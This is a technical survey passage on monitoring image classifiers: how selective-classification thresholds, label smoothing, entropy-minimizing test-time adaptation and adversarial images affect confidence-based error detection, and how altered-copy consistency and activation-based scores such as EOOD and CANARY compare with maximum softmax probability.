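For some groups of images, a misleading cue can also reverse the usual effect of a stricter threshold. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a cue was associated with the correct label. One contained chest X-rays of patients who might have fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

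Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show fluid without a tube:

| | Accuracy on the other 900 | Accuracy on the 100 without a tube | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions accepted | 855 of 900 (95%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 89.5% |
| Only confident predictions accepted | 594 of 600 (99%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 94.7% |

These numbers are invented, but Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in celebrity photographs. A ResNet-50 classified hair color, and the misleading cue was the person's gender. As the threshold became stricter, overall accuracy rose while accuracy in the worst group fell. On the X-rays and the bird pictures, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

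The researchers explain this by giving each prediction a signed confidence, which is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. A threshold removes the predictions whose signed confidence is closest to zero. If a group's signed confidences follow a normal distribution with a mean above zero, more than half its predictions are correct and a stricter threshold raises accuracy. If the mean is below zero, a stricter threshold lowers accuracy. For example, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 31 percent when the monitor accepts every prediction and 18 percent when it accepts only those with an absolute confidence of at least 1.

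Jones and colleagues had more success with networks trained to do well on every group. These networks started with similar accuracy across groups, and stricter thresholds raised accuracy in every group. This training requires someone to identify the cue and label it in the training images.

An operator who can't retrain the network can still record likely cues, such as the hospital or the presence of a tube, in the labeled reference sample and calculate selective risk for each group. A certified threshold limits only the error rate over all accepted predictions. In the example, 5.3 percent of all accepted predictions are wrong, compared with 70 percent of those in the group without a tube.

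### Label smoothing

Some confident errors come from the network's training rather than from the images. Label smoothing often improves accuracy, but it was the suspected reason MSP ranked predictions poorly for some of Cattelan and Silva's accurate networks. Xia and colleagues tested this by training networks that differed only in the amount of smoothing.

With K classes and a smoothing strength a, the training target for class k changes from t_k to

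(1 − a) t_k + a/K

This lowers all the high targets without changing their order, so it might seem harmless. A network doesn't fit every image equally well, though. Xia and colleagues calculate how smoothing changes the training signal and find that it pushes down the logit of the predicted class with a strength of

a(q − 1/K)

where q is the true probability that the prediction is right. With a = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.090 for a prediction with q = 0.9 and 0.030 for one with q = 0.3. If the network is equally confident in both, smoothing lowers the logit of the probably correct prediction three times as strongly. The probable error therefore ends up looking more reliable by comparison.

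On ImageNet, every network trained with smoothing had to reject nearly all its predictions to keep selective risk within 1 percent. Xia and colleagues then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident tenth of the predictions, 9,088 in each case.

| Smoothing strength | Errors on accepted photographs | Errors on accepted sketches | Share of accepted predictions that were wrong |
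|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Errors on photographs nearly tripled between the first row and the last, while errors on sketches rose almost ninefold. The increase was proportionally largest on the images the network had learned least about, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. The researchers used MSP for these tests and report that other softmax-based scores behaved similarly.

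The same problem appeared in networks that label every pixel of a street scene. A network trained with smoothing and one trained without it both misclassified part of a sidewalk as road, but only the one trained without smoothing showed clear uncertainty there.

Cattelan and Silva's normalized largest logit reverses much of this damage. Xia and colleagues explain that, after smoothing, errors tend to have a higher largest logit than correct predictions with the same MSP, and normalization lowers the confidence assigned to predictions with a high largest logit. Normalization had little effect on networks trained without smoothing.

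The operator may not know whether the developers used smoothing. Xia and colleagues note that smoothing is so common for ImageNet networks that papers sometimes do not mention it. Comparing MSP with the normalized score on a labeled reference sample is a more reliable check than reading the documentation.

### Adaptation that minimizes entropy

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network to new conditions while it is in use, without labels, often by making its predictions on incoming images less uncertain. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts a small set of scaling and shifting parameters in the network to lower the entropy of its predictions.

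This makes the monitored quantity a training target. Entropy falls if the network learns to recognize the new images better, but *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two easier ways to lower it. The network can scale up all its logits, or it can push every image toward the same class. In a two-class network, doubling logits that differ by 1 lowers the entropy from 0.58 to 0.37 nats without changing the predicted class.

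Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, report both good and bad outcomes with a ResNet-50. They trained one version to find tumors in tissue slides from one hospital and adapted it to slides from other hospitals. They adapted another version, trained on ImageNet, to photographs with severe artificial fog. The table shows how often the network predicted a particular class.

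| New images | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides from hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Slides from hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs with fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

On slides from hospital 5, the adapted network missed every tumor. An entropy monitor would have seen predictions becoming more and more certain.

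According to Nielen and colleagues, the failure starts before adaptation, when the shift moves the features of many tumor slides across the boundary into the "normal" region. Adaptation then pulls nearby images closer together without moving the boundary, so the misplaced slides move further from it and bring others with them. This skews the predictions further toward "normal", and the next update starts from a worse state.

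Averages can hide such failures. Averaged over all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised the ResNet's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes) from 87.4 to 87.9 percent, but on many individual pairs balanced accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Adaptation works well in other cases, such as on severely corrupted ImageNet photographs, where it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 39.8 to 51.9 percent.

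Confidence can become misleading even when the network does not collapse. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that Tent tripled the calibration error on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that calibration error tends to grow as adaptation makes a network more accurate. In *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025), confidence rose at every level of corruption, and fastest at the most severe level, where accuracy is usually lowest.

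The entropy of individual images also reveals little about the source of the improvement. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) removed all the images that the network already classified correctly and adapted it to the rest. Accuracy on other images rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when the network adapted to all the images. Adaptation evidently works without confident, correct predictions, so a fall in entropy is poor evidence that it has worked.

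Nielen and colleagues reduce the risk of collapse by giving less weight to images assigned to classes that the network predicts often. The weight is 1/(KP), where K is the number of classes and P is the share of predictions that go to the image's predicted class. If a two-class network predicts "normal" for 85 percent of slides, each of those slides gets a weight of 0.59 and each predicted tumor gets 3.33. The weighting raised average accuracy across the hospitals to 96.5 percent, with no collapses. They warn that the estimate of P can become unreliable when the true mix of classes is very uneven.

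The weighted method still minimizes entropy, so it improves the classifier but does not make entropy a reliable sign of errors. Nam and colleagues instead estimate confidence by slightly changing the contrast and similar properties of an image's internal features, then counting how often the prediction stays the same. Their method reduced calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points compared with conventional methods, but it requires access to the first layer of the network.

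An operator can keep an unadapted copy of the network and calculate entropy from that copy. This would provide a stable comparison with the reference sample, although the copy's errors would no longer match those of the adapted network. The operator can also count how often the adapted network predicts each class. If it classifies a quarter of the pictures from a camera in fog as geysers, the system needs attention even if the entropy is low.

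A customer of an outside provider may not know that the network has changed. The customer could detect a change by sending the same small set of images every day, because an unaltered network should return the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. If they differ by more than that, the old threshold and reference entropies no longer apply.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The alteration may be too small for a person to notice. It differs from ordinary noise because the attacker chooses it to affect the classifier's prediction for that image.

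A small alteration to an image can have a large effect because it is spread over many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a tiny change to each one moves the gap between two logits by 0.005 in the same direction, the gap moves by about 15 in total. That is enough to turn a lead of 5 for the correct class into a lead of 10 for a wrong one. The output entropy is then close to zero because the image is well past the boundary between the two classes, whereas an image that had only just crossed it would have high entropy.

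Entropy does not depend on which class has which probability, so an attack that only swaps the probabilities of the correct class and a wrong one leaves the entropy unchanged.

Hein and colleagues measured confidence on CIFAR-10 test images altered so that no pixel value changed by more than a tenth of its range. The average MSP was 1.000 to three decimal places, compared with 0.949 on the original images, so a monitor would have rated predictions on the altered images as more reliable. Their training on noise lowered the average for altered images to 0.633, although it included no adversarial images. This improvement is useful, but it was measured against only one kind of attack.

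Detectors for adversarial images have repeatedly failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. An output-only monitor also depends on the provider's honesty, since a provider can report confidence values that the network did not produce.

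## What repeated queries and access to activations add

A confident error can have the same entropy as a confident correct prediction, so telling them apart requires other evidence. A monitor can send the classifier slightly altered copies of an image and check whether the prediction stays the same. This requires only the classifier's output, so a customer who rents the classifier can do it. Someone with access to the network can also read its activations, which contain information missing from the output. Both approaches can help against attacks, but they add little to MSP for finding ordinary errors.

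### Querying the classifier with altered copies

If a prediction changes when someone rotates the photograph by two degrees, it looks fragile. Kalita and Singh tested whether this fragility reveals errors. They used six alterations that should be too mild to change the correct label:

- a rotation of two degrees
- 10 percent more brightness
- 10 percent more contrast
- faint random noise
- a slight blur
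- moderate JPEG compression

Label stability is the share of altered copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation is the average change in MSP between the original and the copies. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus confidence deviation. If five of the six copies keep the label and MSP changes by 0.06 on average, label stability is 0.83 and the consistency score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89.

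Label stability can be measured even when a service returns only labels, but it is coarse, since with six altered copies it can take only seven values. On STL-10, the frozen CNNs kept their original label under all six alterations for at least 85 percent of images. Those images all share the highest value, so label stability cannot rank them against one another.

The size of an alteration is a poor guide to its effect. On CIFAR-10, extra brightness changed the pixel values about twice as much as compression did, but it changed only 2.8 percent of the labels, while compression changed 21.7 percent. The two-degree rotation had no effect on OCTMNIST's retinal scans, which are only 28 pixels wide. No point moves as much as half a pixel horizontally or vertically, so rounding to the nearest pixel restores the original image. An operator should check what each alteration does before running the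 extra queries.

The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors on unaltered test images.

| Networks | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CNNs with a new final layer, four collections | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| CNNs trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

For the frozen CNNs, the consistency score was 0.057 below MSP (95 percent interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it was lower in all 16 configurations. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Label stability may still be useful to a customer who receives only labels, since 0.70 is well above guessing, but MSP is the better choice when the customer receives at least the top probability.

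Altered copies did not help with confident errors either. Each run included about 600 predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, of which about 15 were wrong. Among these predictions, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance, and the consistency score reached 0.692, compared with 0.773 for the margin. When Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six alterations in steps, the consistency score's AUROC on the fully trained CNNs fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

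Averaging the probabilities over several copies was a better use of the extra queries than counting disagreements. With mirrored and slightly shifted copies, the average confidence had an AUROC of 0.939 on the fully trained CNNs, compared with 0.920 for MSP from a single query. On a separate group of 13 networks with new final layers, however, both scores had an AUROC of 0.865.

### Why a changed label mostly repeats the margin

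A short proof by Kalita and Singh explains most of these results. Suppose the classifier predicts class a, and an alteration changes each logit z_i by an amount d_i. The label can change to another class b only if b's new logit at least equals a's:

z_b + d_b ≥ z_a + d_a

Rearranging gives

z_a − z_b ≤ d_b − d_a

The margin is a's lead over its closest rival, so it cannot exceed z_a − z_b. The right-hand side is at most |d_a| + |d_b|. This in turn is at most √2 × √(d_a² + d_b²), because (u + v)² never exceeds 2(u² + v²). Changes in the other logits can only increase the total displacement, ‖d‖ = √(Σ d_i²). A changed label therefore implies that

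margin ≤ √2 × ‖d‖

For example, if the logits are 5, 2 and 0, the margin is 3, and an alteration can change the label only if it displaces the logits by at least 3/√2, or about 2.12. A displacement of exactly 3/√2 is enough only if the largest logit falls by 1.5 and the second rises by 1.5.

Whether a label changes thus depends on the margin and on how the alteration moves the logits. The original query already provides the margin. Altered copies can add information only if, among images with the same original output, the alteration moves the logits differently for wrong predictions than for correct ones.

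To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each run into ten groups by margin and compared displacements within each group. Displacement separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an average AUROC of only 0.515, and its AUROC was above 0.5 in 37 of 84 runs. Label stability did little better, at 0.535. The alterations moved the logits of right and wrong predictions by similar amounts, so the labels that changed were mostly those with small margins, and a monitor could have flagged the same images after one query.

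The inequality also lets the operator predict whether alterations would change a new image's label, without altering that image. The operator first alters the images in a reference sample, which need not be labeled, and multiplies each image's largest displacement by √2. With 1,000 reference images and an allowed failure rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. The monitor certifies any new image whose margin exceeds the threshold. For images from the same source as the reference sample, the chance that the monitor certifies an image and an alteration changes its label is at most 5 percent.

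The guarantee held in all 84 runs, and at most 0.3 percent of images violated it in any run. On average the monitor certified 23 percent of images. The classifiers were right on 98.9 percent of these and on 82.6 percent of the others. However, that difference comes from the high margin threshold, and the guarantee covers changed labels rather than errors. The method can also be too strict to be useful, since it certified only 1.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images for the frozen CNNs.

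Kalita and Singh calculate displacements from logits. The logarithms of the probabilities would also work if the service has not rounded any probability to zero, because the proof uses only differences between classes.

### Noise and attacks

Repeated queries are more useful when something in the image, such as noise, has distorted the original output. Kalita and Singh tested 14 CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Across all corruptions, the consistency score was slightly worse than MSP, at 0.828 against 0.835. But on the four types of noise, it scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin, and on blurred images about 0.04 lower.

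The networks were overconfident on noisy images, where their average MSP exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. Blur was the most useful alteration. A score based on blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878 on these images, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring averages neighboring pixels, which cancels part of the noise, so a prediction that depended on the noise is likely to change.

An operator can use this only if they know that noise is the problem. The researchers also trained a model to combine the consistency measures with ordinary confidence scores, and measured how much the consistency measures added. The gain on noisy images depended heavily on the training images.

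| Training images for the combined score | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other types of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, without any noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |

On blurred images, the combined score did 0.046 worse than confidence alone when it was trained on the other families of corruption. The consistency measures are therefore a poor safeguard against an unforeseen shift. They could help with a camera that produces noisy images every night, because the operator can collect and label some of those images in advance.

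The results are more striking for adversarial images. Kalita and Singh attacked the same 14 networks with projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes an image in small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's loss. A budget limits the total change to each pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 2/255 allows a change of at most 2, which is hard to see. The table shows the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones.

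| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that, given an attacked and a clean image, the score usually rates the clean one as more suspect. At an AUROC of 0.37, this happens in 63 percent of pairs. At the largest attack budget, it happened with MSP in almost 98 percent of pairs, because the attack had made the classifier extremely confident in a wrong class.

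Reversing the score, so that the monitor flags high confidence, would turn 0.023 into 0.977. But the monitor would then also flag the classifier's most reliable predictions on clean images and accept its ordinary errors. An attacker could evade it by stopping the attack at a normal level of confidence.

The consistency score does well here because blur and similar alterations partly undo the attack, which depends on precise pixel values. The researchers predicted before the experiment that this score would beat MSP and the margin, and it did in all 42 runs at every budget. Label stability alone also far outperformed MSP, so a customer who receives only labels can get some protection against this attack.

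That attack took no account of the monitor, however. Kalita and Singh also tried one that rewards altered copies for keeping the new label and a similar confidence. They tested it on four of the networks. These are the results at a budget of 8/255, with the consistency score's AUROC in the last two columns:

| Weight given to stability | Attacks that changed the label | Telling attacked images from clean ones | Finding errors among attacked images |
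|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 |

At the highest weight, the consistency score no longer detected the attacks, but few of them still worked. Missing an attacked image does little harm if the classifier still labels it correctly. The middle row is more worrying for an operator because the attacks became harder to detect but kept most of their success rate. A better attack might succeed more often and be even harder to detect. The researchers tested only one type of adaptive attack, with 20 steps, and do not claim that the score is robust.

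### Errors that survive every alteration

Some wrong predictions are as stable as correct ones. On OCTMNIST, the frozen ResNet-18 was right on only 63 percent of scans, but its average consistency score was 0.93.

The changed mix of classes partly explains this. In the training data, 47 percent of scans show a normal retina and only 8 percent show drusen, which are deposits under the retina. In the test set, each of the four classes makes up a quarter of the scans. The network had learned to favor the common classes and recognized 12 percent of the drusen scans. A slight blur or a little extra contrast does not remove this bias, so the altered copies tend to get the same wrong label.

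An operator who knows the new class frequencies can correct for them using only the output. Each class's probability is multiplied by its new frequency divided by its training frequency, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Here the factor is 3.1 (0.25/0.08) for drusen and 0.53 (0.25/0.47) for a normal retina. If a scan has a probability of 0.50 for normal and 0.10 for drusen, the values before rescaling are 0.27 and 0.31, so drusen becomes more likely than normal.

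Over 33 runs with different CNNs and training methods, the networks recognized 53 percent of drusen scans with this correction, up from 14 percent. The gap between average consistency and accuracy shrank from 26 to 16 percentage points. When Kalita and Singh estimated the new frequencies from unlabeled scans, the gap shrank only to 22 points.

They then produced the same effect deliberately on CIFAR-10 by removing 98 percent of the bird and cat pictures from the training data. The network recognized only 9 percent of the birds and cats in the test set, yet it gave altered copies of these pictures the same label it gave the originals 82 percent of the time. The gap between consistency and accuracy grew from 6 to 17.5 points, and correcting for class frequencies reduced it to 8.3. This is good evidence that a changed class mix can cause stable errors, but on OCTMNIST it explains less than half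 of the gap. A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of 21 points, so features learned from ordinary photographs cannot fully explain the rest.

Stable errors also make consistency a poor basis for estimating accuracy without labels. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average thresholded confidence misestimated accuracy by 4.9 percentage points when it used MSP and by 12.4 points when it used the consistency score.

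### Entropy inside the network

An activation monitor can also compute an entropy. A simple method is to sort the values in one layer into bins and apply the entropy formula to the share of values in each bin. If half the values fall in one bin and a quarter in each of two others, the entropy is 1.04 nats. This entropy measures how varied the values are, while output entropy measures how many classes are plausible, so a photograph of a blank wall could have low activation entropy and high output entropy.

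Nazeri and Hafez report that adversarial images consistently shifted activation entropy by 7 percent in the early convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network. Their monitor detected the attacks with 90 percent accuracy, with false-positive and false-negative rates both below 20 percent. Output entropy is weakest against attacks like these, so a signal from elsewhere in the network would be valuable.

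How well a monitor can detect attacks from a 7 percent shift in average entropy depends on how much entropy varies between clean images. Suppose clean images average 2.00 nats and attacked ones 2.14, and both groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.05 nats, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about 8 percent of each group. If it is 0.20 nats, the same threshold misclassifies about 36 percent.

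Nazeri and Hafez also claim "complete separation" between the entropies of clean and adversarial images, which is hard to reconcile with their accuracy of 90 percent. If the two groups did not overlap, a threshold between them would classify every image correctly. The monitor may have used a poor threshold, but it is more likely that the average entropies differ clearly while some individual values overlap. At these error rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

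The researchers conclude that CNNs in general encode distribution shifts in their activations. A result from one network can show that the signal exists in that network, but not that it appears in other designs or that the same layers are the best to monitor. Adversarial images are also a special kind of shift, so the result does not establish that activation entropy would react to fog or to images from a new hospital. If it also reacted strongly to harmless changes, the monitor would need a way to tell them from attacks.

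Early layers may not generally be the best place to look. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that attacks often leave early features largely intact and change deeper ones sharply. The paper also compares each clean image with an altered version at every layer, for 12 combinations of a network and an image collection, and calculates how much the difference grows from one layer to the next.

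Attacks produced growth beyond the normal range in 88 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for harmless alterations. On average, one step between layers accounted for 70 percent of the total growth. This suggests that an operator should test several layers before choosing one. It does not directly contradict the result for VGG-16, because a small early change could still shift the entropy measurably.

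A deployed monitor has no clean copy of an image to compare against, so Yun and colleagues built a detector that works on a single image. They trained small networks on clean images to reconstruct the values in earlier layers from those in the last layer. Large reconstruction errors suggest an attack, especially if they are concentrated in a few layers. The full detector also checks how the output changes on altered copies of the image.

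Kalita and Singh also found a strong signal in activations, using 14 networks rather than one. They measured how far the feature vector moved under their six alterations. This distance separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.914, 0.936 and 0.888 at the three budgets, better than the consistency score each time. Their adaptive attack targeted labels and confidence, so it does not show how well this score would withstand an attack aimed at it. The score also did worse than MSP at detecting house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, with an AUROC of 0.768 compared with 0.890.

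For unfamiliar images, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *EOOD*, use the entropy of activations in another way. They divide the network into blocks of layers and measure the conditional entropy between the values that enter a block and those that leave it:

H(before | after) = H(before, after) − H(after)

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about a block's input when its output is known. A higher value means the block has changed the information more. To choose a block without using any unfamiliar images, the researchers cut each training image into nine squares and shuffle the squares. They pick the block whose conditional entropy differs most between the original and shuffled versions.

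The table shows the average AUROC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

| Training images and network | MSP | Energy | EOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.746 | 0.777 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.783 | 0.801 | 0.874 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.725 | 0.807 | 0.773 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 0.680 | 0.788 | 0.829 |

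Averaged across datasets, EOOD beat MSP on every network, often by a wide margin, so access to activations can help much more with detecting unfamiliar images than with finding errors. But on the ImageNet VGG-16, the energy score, which needs only the logits, did better than EOOD. Results also varied widely between datasets. On the CIFAR-100 VGG-16, EOOD reached 0.952 for house numbers but only 0.684 for one collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, where MSP reached 0.788.

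The best block was the tenth of 12 in WideResNet-28 and the twelfth of 16 in WideResNet-50, so the most useful signal in both networks came after the early layers but before the last block. Yang and colleagues correctly chose both blocks using the shuffled images. They tested only unfamiliar images and left attacks to future work, so their results neither confirm nor refute those of Nazeri and Hafez.

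### Distance from the predicted class

Shin and Kim ran the most thorough test of using activations to find errors on familiar classes. Their method, CANARY, checks whether an image's features are typical of the class the network predicts.

One limitation of maximum softmax probability (MSP) is that it barely reflects many changes in a network's features. A ResNet-50's feature vector has 2,048 entries, which the final layer and softmax reduce to a single confidence value. A small change to the features affects MSP most in one direction. MSP stays almost the same if the change is in any of the 2,047 independent directions at right angles to that one, just as altitude stays almost the same for someone walking along the side of a hill.

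This holds for any single score, including entropy and a distance between features. It shows only that another score could add information. A second score helps if it responds to changes that MSP misses and those changes are related to errors.

Shin and Kim found that most distances fail this test. Training concentrates the differences between classes in the features that the final layer uses, so a distance over the whole feature vector largely repeats what MSP measures. For example, on a vision transformer, comparing an image with training images of its predicted class, rather than with all training images, improved the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 percentage points, but the gain shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with MSP.

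CANARY therefore removes the main directions of variation before it measures distance:

1. Collect the feature vectors of all training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most, and remove them. What is left of each vector is its residual.
3. For a new image, calculate the residual and measure its distance to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
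4. Convert this distance and MSP into values between 0 and 1 by comparing them with those of correctly classified held-out images. Low values are suspect.
5. Combine the two values as w ln(MSP value) + (1 − w) ln(distance value). Choose the weight w on ordinary labeled images.

Suppose image A has an MSP value of 0.40 and a distance value of 0.05, meaning that only 5 percent of correctly classified images were further from their class. Image B has an MSP value of 0.30 and a distance value of 0.50. MSP alone ranks B as more suspect. With w = 0.8, A scores −1.33 and B scores −1.10, so A becomes more suspect because of its unusual features. With w = 0.95, the scores are −1.02 and −1.18, and B is again more suspect.

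On Shin and Kim's five networks and 77 shifted image sets, CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of the 385 combinations by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below MSP's. The other activation methods they tested were all much worse than MSP on at least some sets.

This record is less impressive than it sounds, because 75 of the 77 sets contain corrupted versions of the same photographs. A combined score is also unlikely to do much worse than MSP if it gives nearly all its weight to MSP. The gains on CNNs were small:

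| Network and images | Weight on MSP | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of CANARY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.90 | 0.7915 | 0.7959 | 0.0044 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.7871 | 0.7882 | 0.0011 |

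On the ResNet-50, a gain of 0.0012 means that out of every 10,000 pairs of one error and one correct prediction, CANARY puts about 12 more in the right order. The distance alone carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.722 on ordinary images, but MSP already contained most of it.

The gains tended to be larger where MSP ranked errors poorly on ordinary images. Of the three ImageNet CNNs, EfficientNet-B4 gained the most, and MSP ranked its errors worst. On ImageNet-R's paintings and cartoons, its AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841. An operator can therefore get a rough idea of the benefit by first measuring how well MSP ranks errors on a labeled reference sample.

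The method adds little overhead. Storing the residuals took about 0.6 gigabytes for one ImageNet transformer, and computing the distance added about 50 microseconds per image. The main obstacle for a customer is access, because the method needs both the network's features and its training images.

Gogulapati found no benefit from a simpler distance, measured from the average features of the predicted class. The two studies are still reasonably consistent, because that distance used the class-separating directions that CANARY removes and so probably repeated much of what MSP measures. MSP also ranked errors well on Gogulapati's network, which left little room for improvement. The studies differ in network, images and method of combining scores, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

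CANARY cannot detect a confident error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. It also barely raised the AUROC for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, from 0.554 to 0.556, so even with access to activations the monitor was only slightly better than guessing.
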